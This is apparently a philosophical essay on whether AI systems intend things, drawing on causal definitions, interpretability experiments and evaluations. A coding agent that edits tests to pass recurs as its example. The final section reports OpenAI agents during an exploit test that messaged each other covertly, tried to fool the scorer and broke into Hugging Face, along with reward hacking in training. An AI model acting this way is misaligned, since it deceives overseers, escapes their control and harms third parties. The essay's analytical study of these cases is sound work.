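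Kenton and colleagues' proposal improves on the idea that a system is an agent if we can describe its behaviour economically as the pursuit of a goal. That idea could count a rock in a pipe as an agent, because "it blocks the pipe" describes what the rock does economically. They suggest that their proposal can be read either as an alternative to Dennett's intentional stance or as an elaboration of it. On the second reading, the proposal makes the stance easier to test, because the goal we ascribe has to predict what the system would do in changed conditions.

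They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

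If it chooses left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.30, so it should choose right. If the cheese is moved so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, the chances are reversed, and a mouse that has learned about the change chooses left. The same happens if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips the wrong way three times in four.

Further experiments show which of these things the mouse wants for its own sake. For example, the experimenter can deliver the cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that uses the results of many such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove the procedure correct under several assumptions, including that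 every agent makes the best choice in every situation and that experimenters can make any change they need in a way the agent can respond to.

To apply the procedure to the coding agent, an experimenter could make the report independent of the test file's contents and see whether the agent still tries to edit the file. If it stops, it wanted the edit for its effect on the report. But the proof relies on strong assumptions, including that only decisions adapt in the relevant way, so it can't persuade a sceptic who thinks that some systems adapt without deciding anything.

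### The thermostat and its designer

Suppose an engineer rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room instead. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt when its output has a different effect, Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

They reach a different result if the system includes the designers. If the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it therefore adapts, so it counts as an agent.

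The same reasoning applies to most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Developers usually freeze the policy when training ends, so if its outputs then start to have different effects, only retraining would change it. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the training process is an agent but the trained policy generally is not. They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

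The two cases still differ in how the larger system adapts. Any improvement to the thermostat would come from what its designers wanted, as with Davidson's missile. A training process responds to rewards, so it can adapt towards a goal that isn't its designers' and produce a policy that nobody wanted. If training rewards clean reports and editing tests is the easiest way to get them, the process will tend to favour editing the tests, even if every developer would disapprove.

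But if the creation process counts as part of the system, it is hard to limit what counts as an agent. The script that runs the tests every night would have been different if the programmer's needs had been different, so the script and the programmer together would be an agent. The human knee-jerk reflex might have been different if our ancestors had lived in a different world, so the reflex and natural selection together would be one too. Treating these larger systems as agents may be useful for some purposes, but it doesn't establish whether the thermostat, the reflex or the coding agent does anything itself.

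MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, suggest treating adaptation as a matter of degree. A system can adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others, and researchers could measure how fast and how well it does so. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur. On this measure, R-Max adapts faster to the locked test file than the model-free learner does. MacDermott and colleagues propose an agency profile that includes adaptation, freedom to choose, influence on the world and coherence over time.

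The coding agent is difficult to classify because its model's weights stay fixed during a session, yet it responds to new information. If it is told that the test file is locked, for example, it may repair the function instead. This can be described either as the agent learning that its actions now have different effects and adapting, or as a fixed rule receiving another input. Kenton and colleagues count a person who hears about such a change and behaves differently as adapting. It would be inconsistent to describe the coding agent differently only because its rule is stored as weights, although it would adapt only to what a message can convey.

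### Learners without a model of the world

A model-free learner can't do Ward and colleagues' calculation for itself, because it has no model of what its actions lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* argues that such a learner can still have intent if we consider its policy together with its training environment.

The argument relies on a definition by the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The learner's reward serves as something like the want. In training, outputs that led to the reward became more likely, and this history has to serve as the belief. The paper concedes that this may stretch the concept of belief too far, since the learner cannot tell whether the result is possible from its present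 state.

Duff offers another test. A person intends those effects whose absence would, in her eyes at the time, make the action a failure. The paper suggests looking for something like disappointment in learners that store expected rewards. The model-free coding agent expects 10 from changing the test. If someone has locked the file and the agent gets nothing, the error is 0 − 10 = −10. That is a large disappointment, but what the learner missed can't be identified from the number. A clean report followed by a fine of 10 would have produced the same error. Duff's phrase "in her eyes" seems to require more than such an error.

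Ward and colleagues' behavioural test doesn't need the learner to have a model, but it can still give odd results. Suppose every run ends with a clean report whatever the learner does. Editing still earns 9, because it reduces the reward by 1, but doing nothing now earns 10. The learner's stored value for doing nothing starts at 0 and moves 10% of the way towards 10 each time the learner tries it, so it first exceeds 9 on the 22nd attempt. A learner that always picks the option with the highest stored value would never try doing nothing, so it would edit tests forever. Whether a learner passes the behavioural test for intending a clean report therefore depends on how much it experiments, which seems to have little to do with why it edits.

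*Model-Free RL Agents* also accepts that someone has to use a model to work out which results the learner intended, because without one nobody can separate the means to a reward from the side effects of getting it. Ideally, an investigator would have access to the learner's original training environment. This is a reasonable way to explain the learner's behaviour, but it makes the intention depend partly on something outside the learner. On the standard theory, a belief and a desire have to cause the edit when it happens. A training environment that closed months ago isn't a belief the learner holds now, although it can explain how the learner got its stored values.

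### Measures of degree

Ward and colleagues' test gives a yes or no for each outcome, whereas Cano Córdoba's thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposes two quantities, agency and the intention quotient. They apply to agents in a Markov decision process, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Cano Córdoba uses them to look back at a case in which an autonomous system caused unintended harm, and adds counterfactual cases to the evidence.

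Counterfactual cases are useful because a single run may give an agent little chance to reveal its aims. Suppose the coding agent has a 95% chance of getting a clean report if it does nothing and a 100% chance if it edits the test. If it does nothing, we learn little about whether it wants a clean report, because editing would raise the chance by only five percentage points. If instead doing nothing never produced a clean report and editing always did, an agent that still did nothing would probably not care about the report, provided it knew what editing would achieve. A score for intention is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how much the agent could have changed the outcome.

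Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, follow Davidson more closely. They say that an agent acts from its beliefs and desires, that its actions follow rationally from them, and that an observer can explain the actions by citing those beliefs and desires. They look for these features in active inference, a theory from neuroscience. In an active inference program, probabilities for different states of the world serve as beliefs, and a set of preferred observations serves as desires. The program chooses actions that it expects to bring it closer to the preferred observations or to reduce its uncertainty.

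This matches the standard theory well, and an engineer can inspect each part of such a program to find out why it acted. The sceptic's objection that these are mere labels, and the functionalist's reply, apply here as they did to belief-desire-intention programs. The proposal is less helpful for a coding agent built on a language model, whose designers did not build separate components for beliefs and preferences.

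Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, which is how much an agent's choice of action can affect what it observes next. The formula is

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *O*),

where *A* is the action, *O* is the next observation, and *I* is the information that one gives about the other. The maximum is taken over every way of distributing probability among the actions. If each of *n* actions leads to observations that no other action produces, empowerment is log₂ *n* bits.

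One example is a maze with cheese at one end and a shock at the other, in an unknown order. The program can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start, left and right look the same because each gives a 50% chance of cheese, so the program effectively has two options, visiting the cue or picking a side, and its empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. After it has seen the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Once it goes left or right, it is stuck there and its actions make no difference, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

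Wilson and colleagues treat these values as intermediate, high and low agency, but the values measure an agent's situation more than the agent itself. The program has no empowerment once it reaches the cheese, even if it intended to get there. A program that preferred shocks, or had no preferences, would have the same options after seeing the cue, and therefore the same 1.585 bits of empowerment. Empowerment therefore can't show what a system intends, or whether it intends anything.

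The formula assumes that the agent is free to take any of its actions. Wilson and colleagues note that a measure that accounted for the agent's preferences would be 0 for an agent that always seeks the cheese, because it would always do the same thing. By that measure, settling firmly on a plan would reduce agency, whereas Bratman thought that settling on plans was a large part of what makes people capable agents.

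Empowerment values also depend on what counts as a different observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the program also observes its own position. Every action then leads to a different observation, so empowerment is at its maximum before the program has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues built a simpler maze partly for this reason.

### How the model shapes the verdict

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, whether an agent intends an effect of an edit can depend on how we draw the causal diagram. The earlier calculation treated test coverage as a separate effect of the edit, with no influence on the report, even though the report was failing because the test caught the fault. If we draw an arrow from "the test can catch this fault" to the report, then guaranteeing the loss of coverage also guarantees a clean report. Doing nothing then yields 10 instead of 0, so the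 loss of coverage counts as an intended means.

Both diagrams are reasonable. "The file says 11" and "the test no longer catches the fault" describe almost the same event, and Davidson held that a reason applies to an event only under a particular description. The choice of diagram determines which descriptions are available. Ward and colleagues say that an investigator's model has to match the agent's own model for the behavioural test to work. We could ask a person which description they had in mind, but finding out for a coding agent requires evidence about what its internal states represent. The behavioural test was supposed to avoid uncertainty about those states.

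The number of agents can depend on the model too. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning system with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward for each action and an actor that acts on those estimates. A model with variables for both parts contains two agents with different goals, since the critic aims for accurate estimates and the actor for a high estimate. A model without these details contains one agent that pursues the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. MacDermott and colleagues likewise say that agency is relative to the variables in a model. A man whose sprinkler breaks has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. Kenton's *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* adds to the original summary that the method discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

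The definitions also depend on a prior judgment about which events are decisions. Davidson's climber is so unnerved by the thought of letting the other man fall that his grip loosens without his deciding to let go. If we treat the loosening as a decision, the definitions imply that he intended to get rid of the other man, because holding on would have been just as good if the weight were guaranteed to be gone. The behavioural version has the same problem. Without the weight, he would not have had the frightening thought and would have kept his grip, which is also what we would see if he had let go on purpose.

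Ward and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Louis plans to kill his uncle, gets nervous on the way and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. They can say that Louis didn't intend this death because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. But the climber knows who is on his rope, so this explanation doesn't cover him. To get his case right, we first have to decide that the loosening wasn't something he did, which is what a theory of action is supposed to help us decide. The same is true of a crash that wipes the test files. We could use these definitions to work out what the coding agent intended by an action, but we would still need another way to tell its actions from its accidents.

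Ward and colleagues defend their definition partly by showing that its results agree with common sense in examples such as Louis's. This agreement is good evidence that the definition captures how people use the word "intend", but not that everything that satisfies it has a mind. People readily see goals in moving triangles, and a definition could match those judgments perfectly without the triangles wanting anything.

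Ned Block's conversation machine raises the same problem for behavioural tests in general. A similar machine could look up the best action for every possible situation, including those in which an outcome is guaranteed. It would pass the behavioural test for intention without calculating anything. Ward and colleagues cite Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's result that an investigator can work out the correct causal model of an environment from the behaviour of a robustly optimal agent in it. An investigator could therefore recover such a model from the machine's list of actions, but a realist would want to know whether the machine uses the information in that list to choose.

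## Experiments on people's judgements and on language models

A behavioural test can't settle whether a machine has intentions. Two kinds of experiment go further. Psychologists have asked people how they explain what machines do, and computer scientists have altered the internal states of language models to see what changes.

### When people ascribe intentions

In Heider and Simmel's 1944 experiment, 34 students watched a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The students then wrote down what had happened, and all but one described the shapes as living beings. According to Freire and colleagues, viewers saw a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

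Freire and colleagues also report an explanation from the psychologist Justin Barrett. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does very little harm, but the opposite mistake may be fatal. If evolution shaped our sense of agency in this way, we rarely miss agents but often see them where there are none.

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) gave 106 Italian speakers an online questionnaire about the humanoid robot iCub. Each of the questionnaire's 34 items had three photographs of the robot doing something, such as grasping or pointing, and two explanations of what it did, one citing a mental state, such as curiosity, and the other a mechanical cause, such as calibration. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible. The researchers converted the slider's position to a score from 0 (entirely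 mechanical) to 100 (entirely mental).

The average score was 40.73, which indicates a mild preference for mechanical explanations. Averages for single items ranged from 10.07 to 78.16. Of the 89 participants who knew nothing about robots, 27 had a personal average above 50. Their answers clustered towards the ends of the scale, so they mostly chose one explanation or the other for each scene.

The main statistical test in the study is weak. Marchesi and colleagues compared the average score with 0 and found it significantly higher, but scores can't go below 0, so even occasional mental explanations would push the average above it. They also didn't ask about a person or a simpler machine, which makes it hard to say whether an average of 40.73 is high.

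The scores for single items are more informative, because the robot and its expression stayed the same while the scene changed. The published item averages have a mean of about 50 for the 13 scenarios that include a person and about 35 for the other 21. Marchesi and colleagues report no difference between social and solitary scenes, but they tested whether answers to similar scenes varied together, not whether the averages differed. The explanations also changed from item to item, so their wording may account for some of the gap. Still, people seem to have been more willing to attribute a mind to the same robot when the scene included a person.

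People also differ in how readily they explain a robot's behaviour by its mental states, and *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a similar task to measure these differences. Freire and colleagues describe another study by Spatola, which found that belief in spirits in nature made East Asian participants more willing to attribute thought to robots, but not emotion, and made Western participants more willing to attribute emotion, but not thought.

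Ratings on a slider don't show whether people mean what they say. Markus Kneer studied a more demanding attribution, lying, which on most accounts requires an intention to deceive. In an experiment published in 2021, participants judged a person or a robot that had told a falsehood. They were about as willing to say that the robot intended to deceive, to say that it had lied, and to blame it as they were for the person.

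Michael Stuart and Kneer then studied recklessness by telling just over 500 people about a person, a group or a robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. Participants attributed similar mental states to all three. When given the option to say that the robot "knew" about the risk only in a figurative sense, they mostly declined. Stories are limited as evidence because readers tend to accept what a story tells them, and they might judge a real robot differently.

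These results do count against the argument that the word "intention" excludes machines by definition, as "bachelor" excludes husbands. If it did, a lying robot should sound as absurd as a married bachelor, and evidently it doesn't. Someone who holds that software has no intentions therefore needs an argument about software, such as Keshet's, rather than an appeal to the meaning of the word.

But the results can't show that any machine has intentions. People attribute intentions based on what they see or are told in a story, and they may be wrong, as they would be if they took the film of the triangles literally. Marchesi and colleagues make the same point about their robot. Even an interpretivist can't rely on the scores, because they record which explanation people preferred, not whether it helped anyone predict the robot. Fluent conversation doesn't show that a machine has intentions either.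 Freire and colleagues note that a program that converses well may only produce a stronger version of the illusion that early chatbots produced.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers have to examine a machine's internal workings to find out whether anything in it functions as an intention. Rhyming verse is a good place to start because the end of the line has to rhyme, so a writer who plans ahead will choose the earlier words to suit the last one.

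In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable things such as a word or a sound. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Since the model produces one token at a time, it could instead have chosen a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line.

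The researchers then altered these features. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that when they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". It dropped the comparison with "like", which was only useful for leading to "rabbit". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* adds that when they suppressed the feature for the rhyme, the line ended with "jaguar". The researchers also planted "rabbit" or "green" in a sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time, whether or not it rhymed.

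This is better evidence than a successful prediction because when the researchers changed one internal state, both the outcome and the steps towards it changed to match. So the model had a state that represented a result it had not yet reached and helped to bring that result about.

Whether this state is an intention depends on the account. It comes close to what Davidson's early account required, since "rabbit" was active because it would complete the rhyme. It is further from Bratman's account. "Rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and when the researchers suppressed one, the other took over. That looks more like two competing inclinations than a settled decision. One line of verse also leaves little time to observe commitment, and the researchers didn't test whether the model would keep to "rabbit" if a better rhyme turned up halfway.

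Maar and colleagues point out that Anthropic's evidence came from a few examples in one model that outsiders can't examine. They tested 23 models whose internal workings are open to anyone, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They distinguish forward planning, in which the model represents the coming rhyme early, from backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

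Their method is simple. They recorded a model's internal activity at the end of many first lines that rhyme with "sick", did the same for lines that rhyme with "pain", and took the difference between the averages:

steering vector = 1.5 × (mean activity for "pain" lines − mean activity for "sick" lines).

They then gave the model a new line that rhymed with "sick" and added this vector to its activity at a single token, either the last word or the line break. Apart from some of those worst at rhyming, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. This suggests that they had already represented the rhyme at that token, since otherwise the change should have had no predictable effect several words later. One model had continued a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the researchers steered it towards words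 like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took couplets the models had written, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and had the models complete what was left. The remaining text contained no rhyme to match. Yet all the models supplied a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made such a word more likely.

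*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) came to a different conclusion about the Qwen-3 family of models, finding that they plan forward but not backward when they complete couplets. In versions with 8 to 14 billion parameters, steering changed the final rhyme and the words before it. But different words count as backward planning only if they make the new rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues also studied Qwen-3 models, using a different test, and found that the models' lines did lead towards the rhyme.

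*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple programs for reading information from a model's internal activity. The probes found information about the rhyme concentrated at the last word of the first line and at the line break. This is weaker evidence of planning than steering provides. The last word determines the rhyme, so we would expect to find the information there, and a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

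### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. Someone making tea can tell you so without looking at her hands. If she says she hadn't realised she was boiling the kettle dry, she wasn't doing that intentionally.

Anscombe illustrated this practical knowledge with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective writes down the margarine as butter, the mistake is in the detective's record.

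A coding agent may say that it changed the 12 to an 11 to get a clean report. It could know this the way the detective does, by reading the log of its own commands. For Anscombe, that would be a poor sign of intention, since anyone else could read the log too.

An experiment in Lindsey (2026), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, helps to separate the two cases. Users of Claude models can write part of a reply themselves, so that the model continues from words it didn't produce. Lindsey showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it typically replied that the word was an accident.

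In other runs, Lindsey planted a pattern of activity for "bread" while the model was processing the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. The model was then more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. He used 50 pairs of sentences and words, and included several controls:

- In some runs he planted the pattern for a different, random word, to make sure that interference alone was not responsible.
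- In others he planted the right pattern only after the word had appeared, and this had no similar effect.
- He also checked that the model could still copy out the original sentence, so the planted pattern had not simply overwritten what it read.

The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in others. These models therefore seem to judge whether a word was their own partly from their earlier internal states, as well as from the conversation.

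That is more than the detective can do, but it isn't quite practical knowledge. The model wrongly accepted "bread", which Lindsey had put there, because it treated an earlier internal state as a sign of what it had meant. Anscombe's shopper doesn't infer what he means to buy from signs. His intention guides what he puts in the basket, so if the two don't match, the mistake is in the shopping. A better test would use a word the model produced itself and check whether its answer depends on the same state that produced the word.

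A simpler possible explanation is that planting "bread" just made the word seem likely in that place. The model could then have called likely words intended and unlikely ones accidental, without representing any intention of its own. Lindsey acknowledges that the mechanisms behind his results might be shallow, and that he has not directly shown that the models represent their own states.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) develops this kind of objection against another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he told models that he might inject a "thought" into them and asked whether they noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

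Singh and colleagues suggest that the models may have noticed only that something was odd. They added a condition in which they left the model's internal states alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain topic. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, reproduced Lindsey's basic result but also reported injected thoughts in this condition. The models still couldn't tell the two kinds of manipulation apart when they were given a third answer, for manipulation through the text, so the lack of a suitable answer doesn't seem to explain the mistake. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on Lindsey's models, because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders the necessary access.

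This criticism does not apply directly to the "bread" experiment, because Lindsey's control with random words shows that a general oddity was not enough to produce the result. However, Singh and colleagues also require evidence that a model represents its own states as such, and this experiment doesn't provide that either.

Models can give wrong accounts of how they do things. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. People don't know how their neurons add numbers either, and Anscombe never claimed that they do. But a person who carries the 1 generally knows that they did, while the model's explanation included a step for which the researchers found no counterpart.

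Lindsey also asked models to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their internal activity matched the pattern for aquariums more closely than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though the match was often above normal in that case too. In the newer models, the pattern faded before the final stage of processing, so it had little chance of affecting what they wrote. The pattern seems to have intentionality, because it is about aquariums, without being an intention to do anything.

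### Pursuing a given goal

The rhyme experiments concern a single line. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied longer tasks and asked how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal that someone has given it. A model may fail because it can't do the task or because it doesn't make the effort, and a plain success rate combines the two. They therefore define goal-directedness as

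(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random ones come to 15 cm on average. The model can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement is slightly off. Suppose it could reach 18 cm by measuring as carefully as it can, but reaches only 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve by testing it separately on each part of the task, such as judging the height of one block.

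One study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. In tasks that involved measuring blocks, every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but did not.

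We might call this laziness or weakness of will in a person, and both presuppose an intention. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. Their method measures only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so it can't detect a competing goal.

The coding agent that edited the test scores very well if good performance means a clean report, since it got one with little effort. It scores badly if good performance means working code, provided it was able to repair the function. We can't use the formula to find out which goal the agent had, because we have to choose a goal before applying it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems improve,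 because a system with other goals may behave well when that is useful to it.

The score does not show whether an agent has intentions. Lazy people have intentions but can score low, and a short program that measures every block a hundred times and stacks the tallest two would score very well.

### Stable preferences

Goldstein and Levinstein thought that instability might be the most serious threat to the view that models have goals. Everitt and colleagues found some stability. Their models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order for how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Models performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, they fell well short of full effort. These findings are evidence only of a stable level of effort, which is different from a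 stable preference for one outcome over another.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025) by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models chose more consistently, so a single scale of value could summarise their choices quite well. Random choices would not produce such a scale. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in 2025 that the preferences models express in surveys can change considerably with the format of the question.

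These findings are compatible. A model may rank outcomes consistently when the question always takes the same form, and rank them differently when the form changes. People's stated preferences also depend on how one asks, but most people have needs that stay the same however the question is asked, and they have to live with what they choose, whereas a model's choices on a questionnaire have no consequences for it. It would be stronger evidence of a preference if a coding agent said it preferred working code and kept to that when a clean report was easier to get.

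### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such evidence is hard to interpret. They are interpretivists about mental states, and they start from the idea that beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so that if we know two we can often work out the third. A dog that wants food and believes there is some on the table will probably go to the table. We usually have a fair idea of what an animal wants, because feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, and so we can infer its beliefs from its behaviour. With language models, we know neither the goals nor the beliefs.

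The edited test is an example. The coding agent may have wanted a clean report and believed that the function was faulty, or it may have wanted working code and believed that the programmer had typed 12 by mistake. Either combination would lead it to change the 12 to an 11. We might decide between them by adding to the request that 12 is the right answer. If the agent then repairs the function, the second explanation looks better. But the agent may have taken the addition as an instruction to leave the test alone, and an agent that wanted a clean report and followed instructions would also have repaired the function.

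Smith and colleagues think this kind of problem is worse with language models than with people or animals. A sentence in the prompt may give a model new information, change what it believes, or lead it to play a part in what it treats as fiction. An experimenter who wants to change one belief and nothing else can't easily tell which of these has happened.

Smith and colleagues also distinguish deception from behaviour that only looks like it. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. They suggest that when models learn in training to alter tests so that they pass, this is probably also a learned reflex rather than a strategy for deceiving anyone.

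That doesn't settle whether the edit was intentional. An agent could change the test to get a clean report without meaning anyone to believe anything false, just as the dog may whine to get into the garden. The suggestion is also only a judgement of what is likely, and different agents may edit tests for different reasons.

In some cases there may be nothing further to find out. Smith and colleagues ask whether someone who tells a colleague that they left their keycard at home believes that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. Several descriptions of the belief fit equally well, and perhaps none is the correct one. A realist may accept this about keycards and still insist that there is a fact about whether the coding agent wanted a clean report or working code.

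The realist's best option is to look inside the model, as the researchers did with the rhymes. They knew what to look for in that case because the first line had already set the rhyme. Nobody has a similar guide to what "wanting a clean report" would look like inside a coding agent. Smith and colleagues warn that there may be no single thing to find, just as Dennett's chess program contained no instruction to get its queen out early.

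They are somewhat more hopeful about agents that act than about models that only talk. When a chatbot contradicts itself, it is hard to know which statement to believe. When a coding agent reports that a function works but deletes the one test that would show otherwise, its action is evidence against its report. Outside a designed experiment, though, such behaviour usually has more possible explanations, and they are harder to rule out.

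## Records of deployed agents and court cases

After an agent has caused real harm, investigators usually have only one course of events to work from, whereas an experimenter can lock a test file and see what a coding agent does next. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so there is an unusually full record of an act that no person intended.

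### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, by using one particular flaw in a target program, and the instructions said it would fail if it used any other route. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do at full strength. The agents were therefore not in public use, but they did harm outside the company.

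Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. They found that many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't give access to the flag. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

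OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found a way to leave messages for each other in a service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without using the flaws. They could have passed by submitting them, since OpenAI's scoring didn't check how an agent got its flag. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. They spent days trying to find out how this scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scorer.

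OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and describes them as a by-product of trying to solve the test. "Unintended" here describes what people at OpenAI intended and leaves open what, if anything, the agents intended. People had made decisions that contributed to the agents' actions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the test. They traced it to agents using the software service as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity took the service down. OpenAI then made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. These decisions may have been careless, but nobody who made them was trying to break into Hugging Face.

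OpenAI explains the agents' conduct mostly by their training. It found many cases of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way that its developers didn't want. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page had no option for this. The agent took control of more of the computer than it should have and changed the time. The reward it received made similar behaviour more likely, and such behaviour became more common over one training run. OpenAI adds that it had trained the main model to be highly persistent, that impossible tasks gave it many occasions to persist, and that messages from other agents drew it further from its task.

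### Whether the motives explain anything

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label each agent with one or more of the reasons it gave. Of these, 97 were looking for access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The AI system classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that the agents were looking for solutions.

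The labels record what an agent mentioned, but an agent that mentions both the scorer and the solutions may have acted on only one of them. Larry's trip to the barber raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Wijk and colleagues also say that they had no time to check the labels in detail.

Words for mental states are common in records of deployed agents. METR (2026) rates incidents partly by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user wanted, so anyone who uses the rating assumes that agents can know such things. The Decoder more cautiously puts "motives" in quotation marks when it reports METR's call for investigations of serious incidents.

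If "motive" is only shorthand, we should be able to replace it with a description of the agents' training and lose nothing. OpenAI's account explains why the agents tended to look for ways around an obstacle, but not why agents that could already produce their flags kept working for days, or why they warned newcomers not to look at the flags. Both make sense given the agents' false belief that the scorer would read everything, because an agent that had seen its flag too early would then be in trouble. An agent that expected the scorer to check only the flag would have handed it in. The belief and the goal together predict things that neither predicts alone, which is what an interpretivist requires of them.

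The agents' behaviour also changed roughly as we would expect from the motive. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the target programs. After other agents looked for a connection and found none, the coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack. However, its record ends shortly afterwards, so it may instead have reached the limit on its work.

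Davidson would also require the belief to have caused the attack. The agents wrote down their reasoning before they acted, which makes it better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But a model can describe one method of adding two numbers while using another, so the written reasoning may not have produced the next step. The obvious experiment is to tell the agents that the scorer checks only the flag and see whether they stop. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers.

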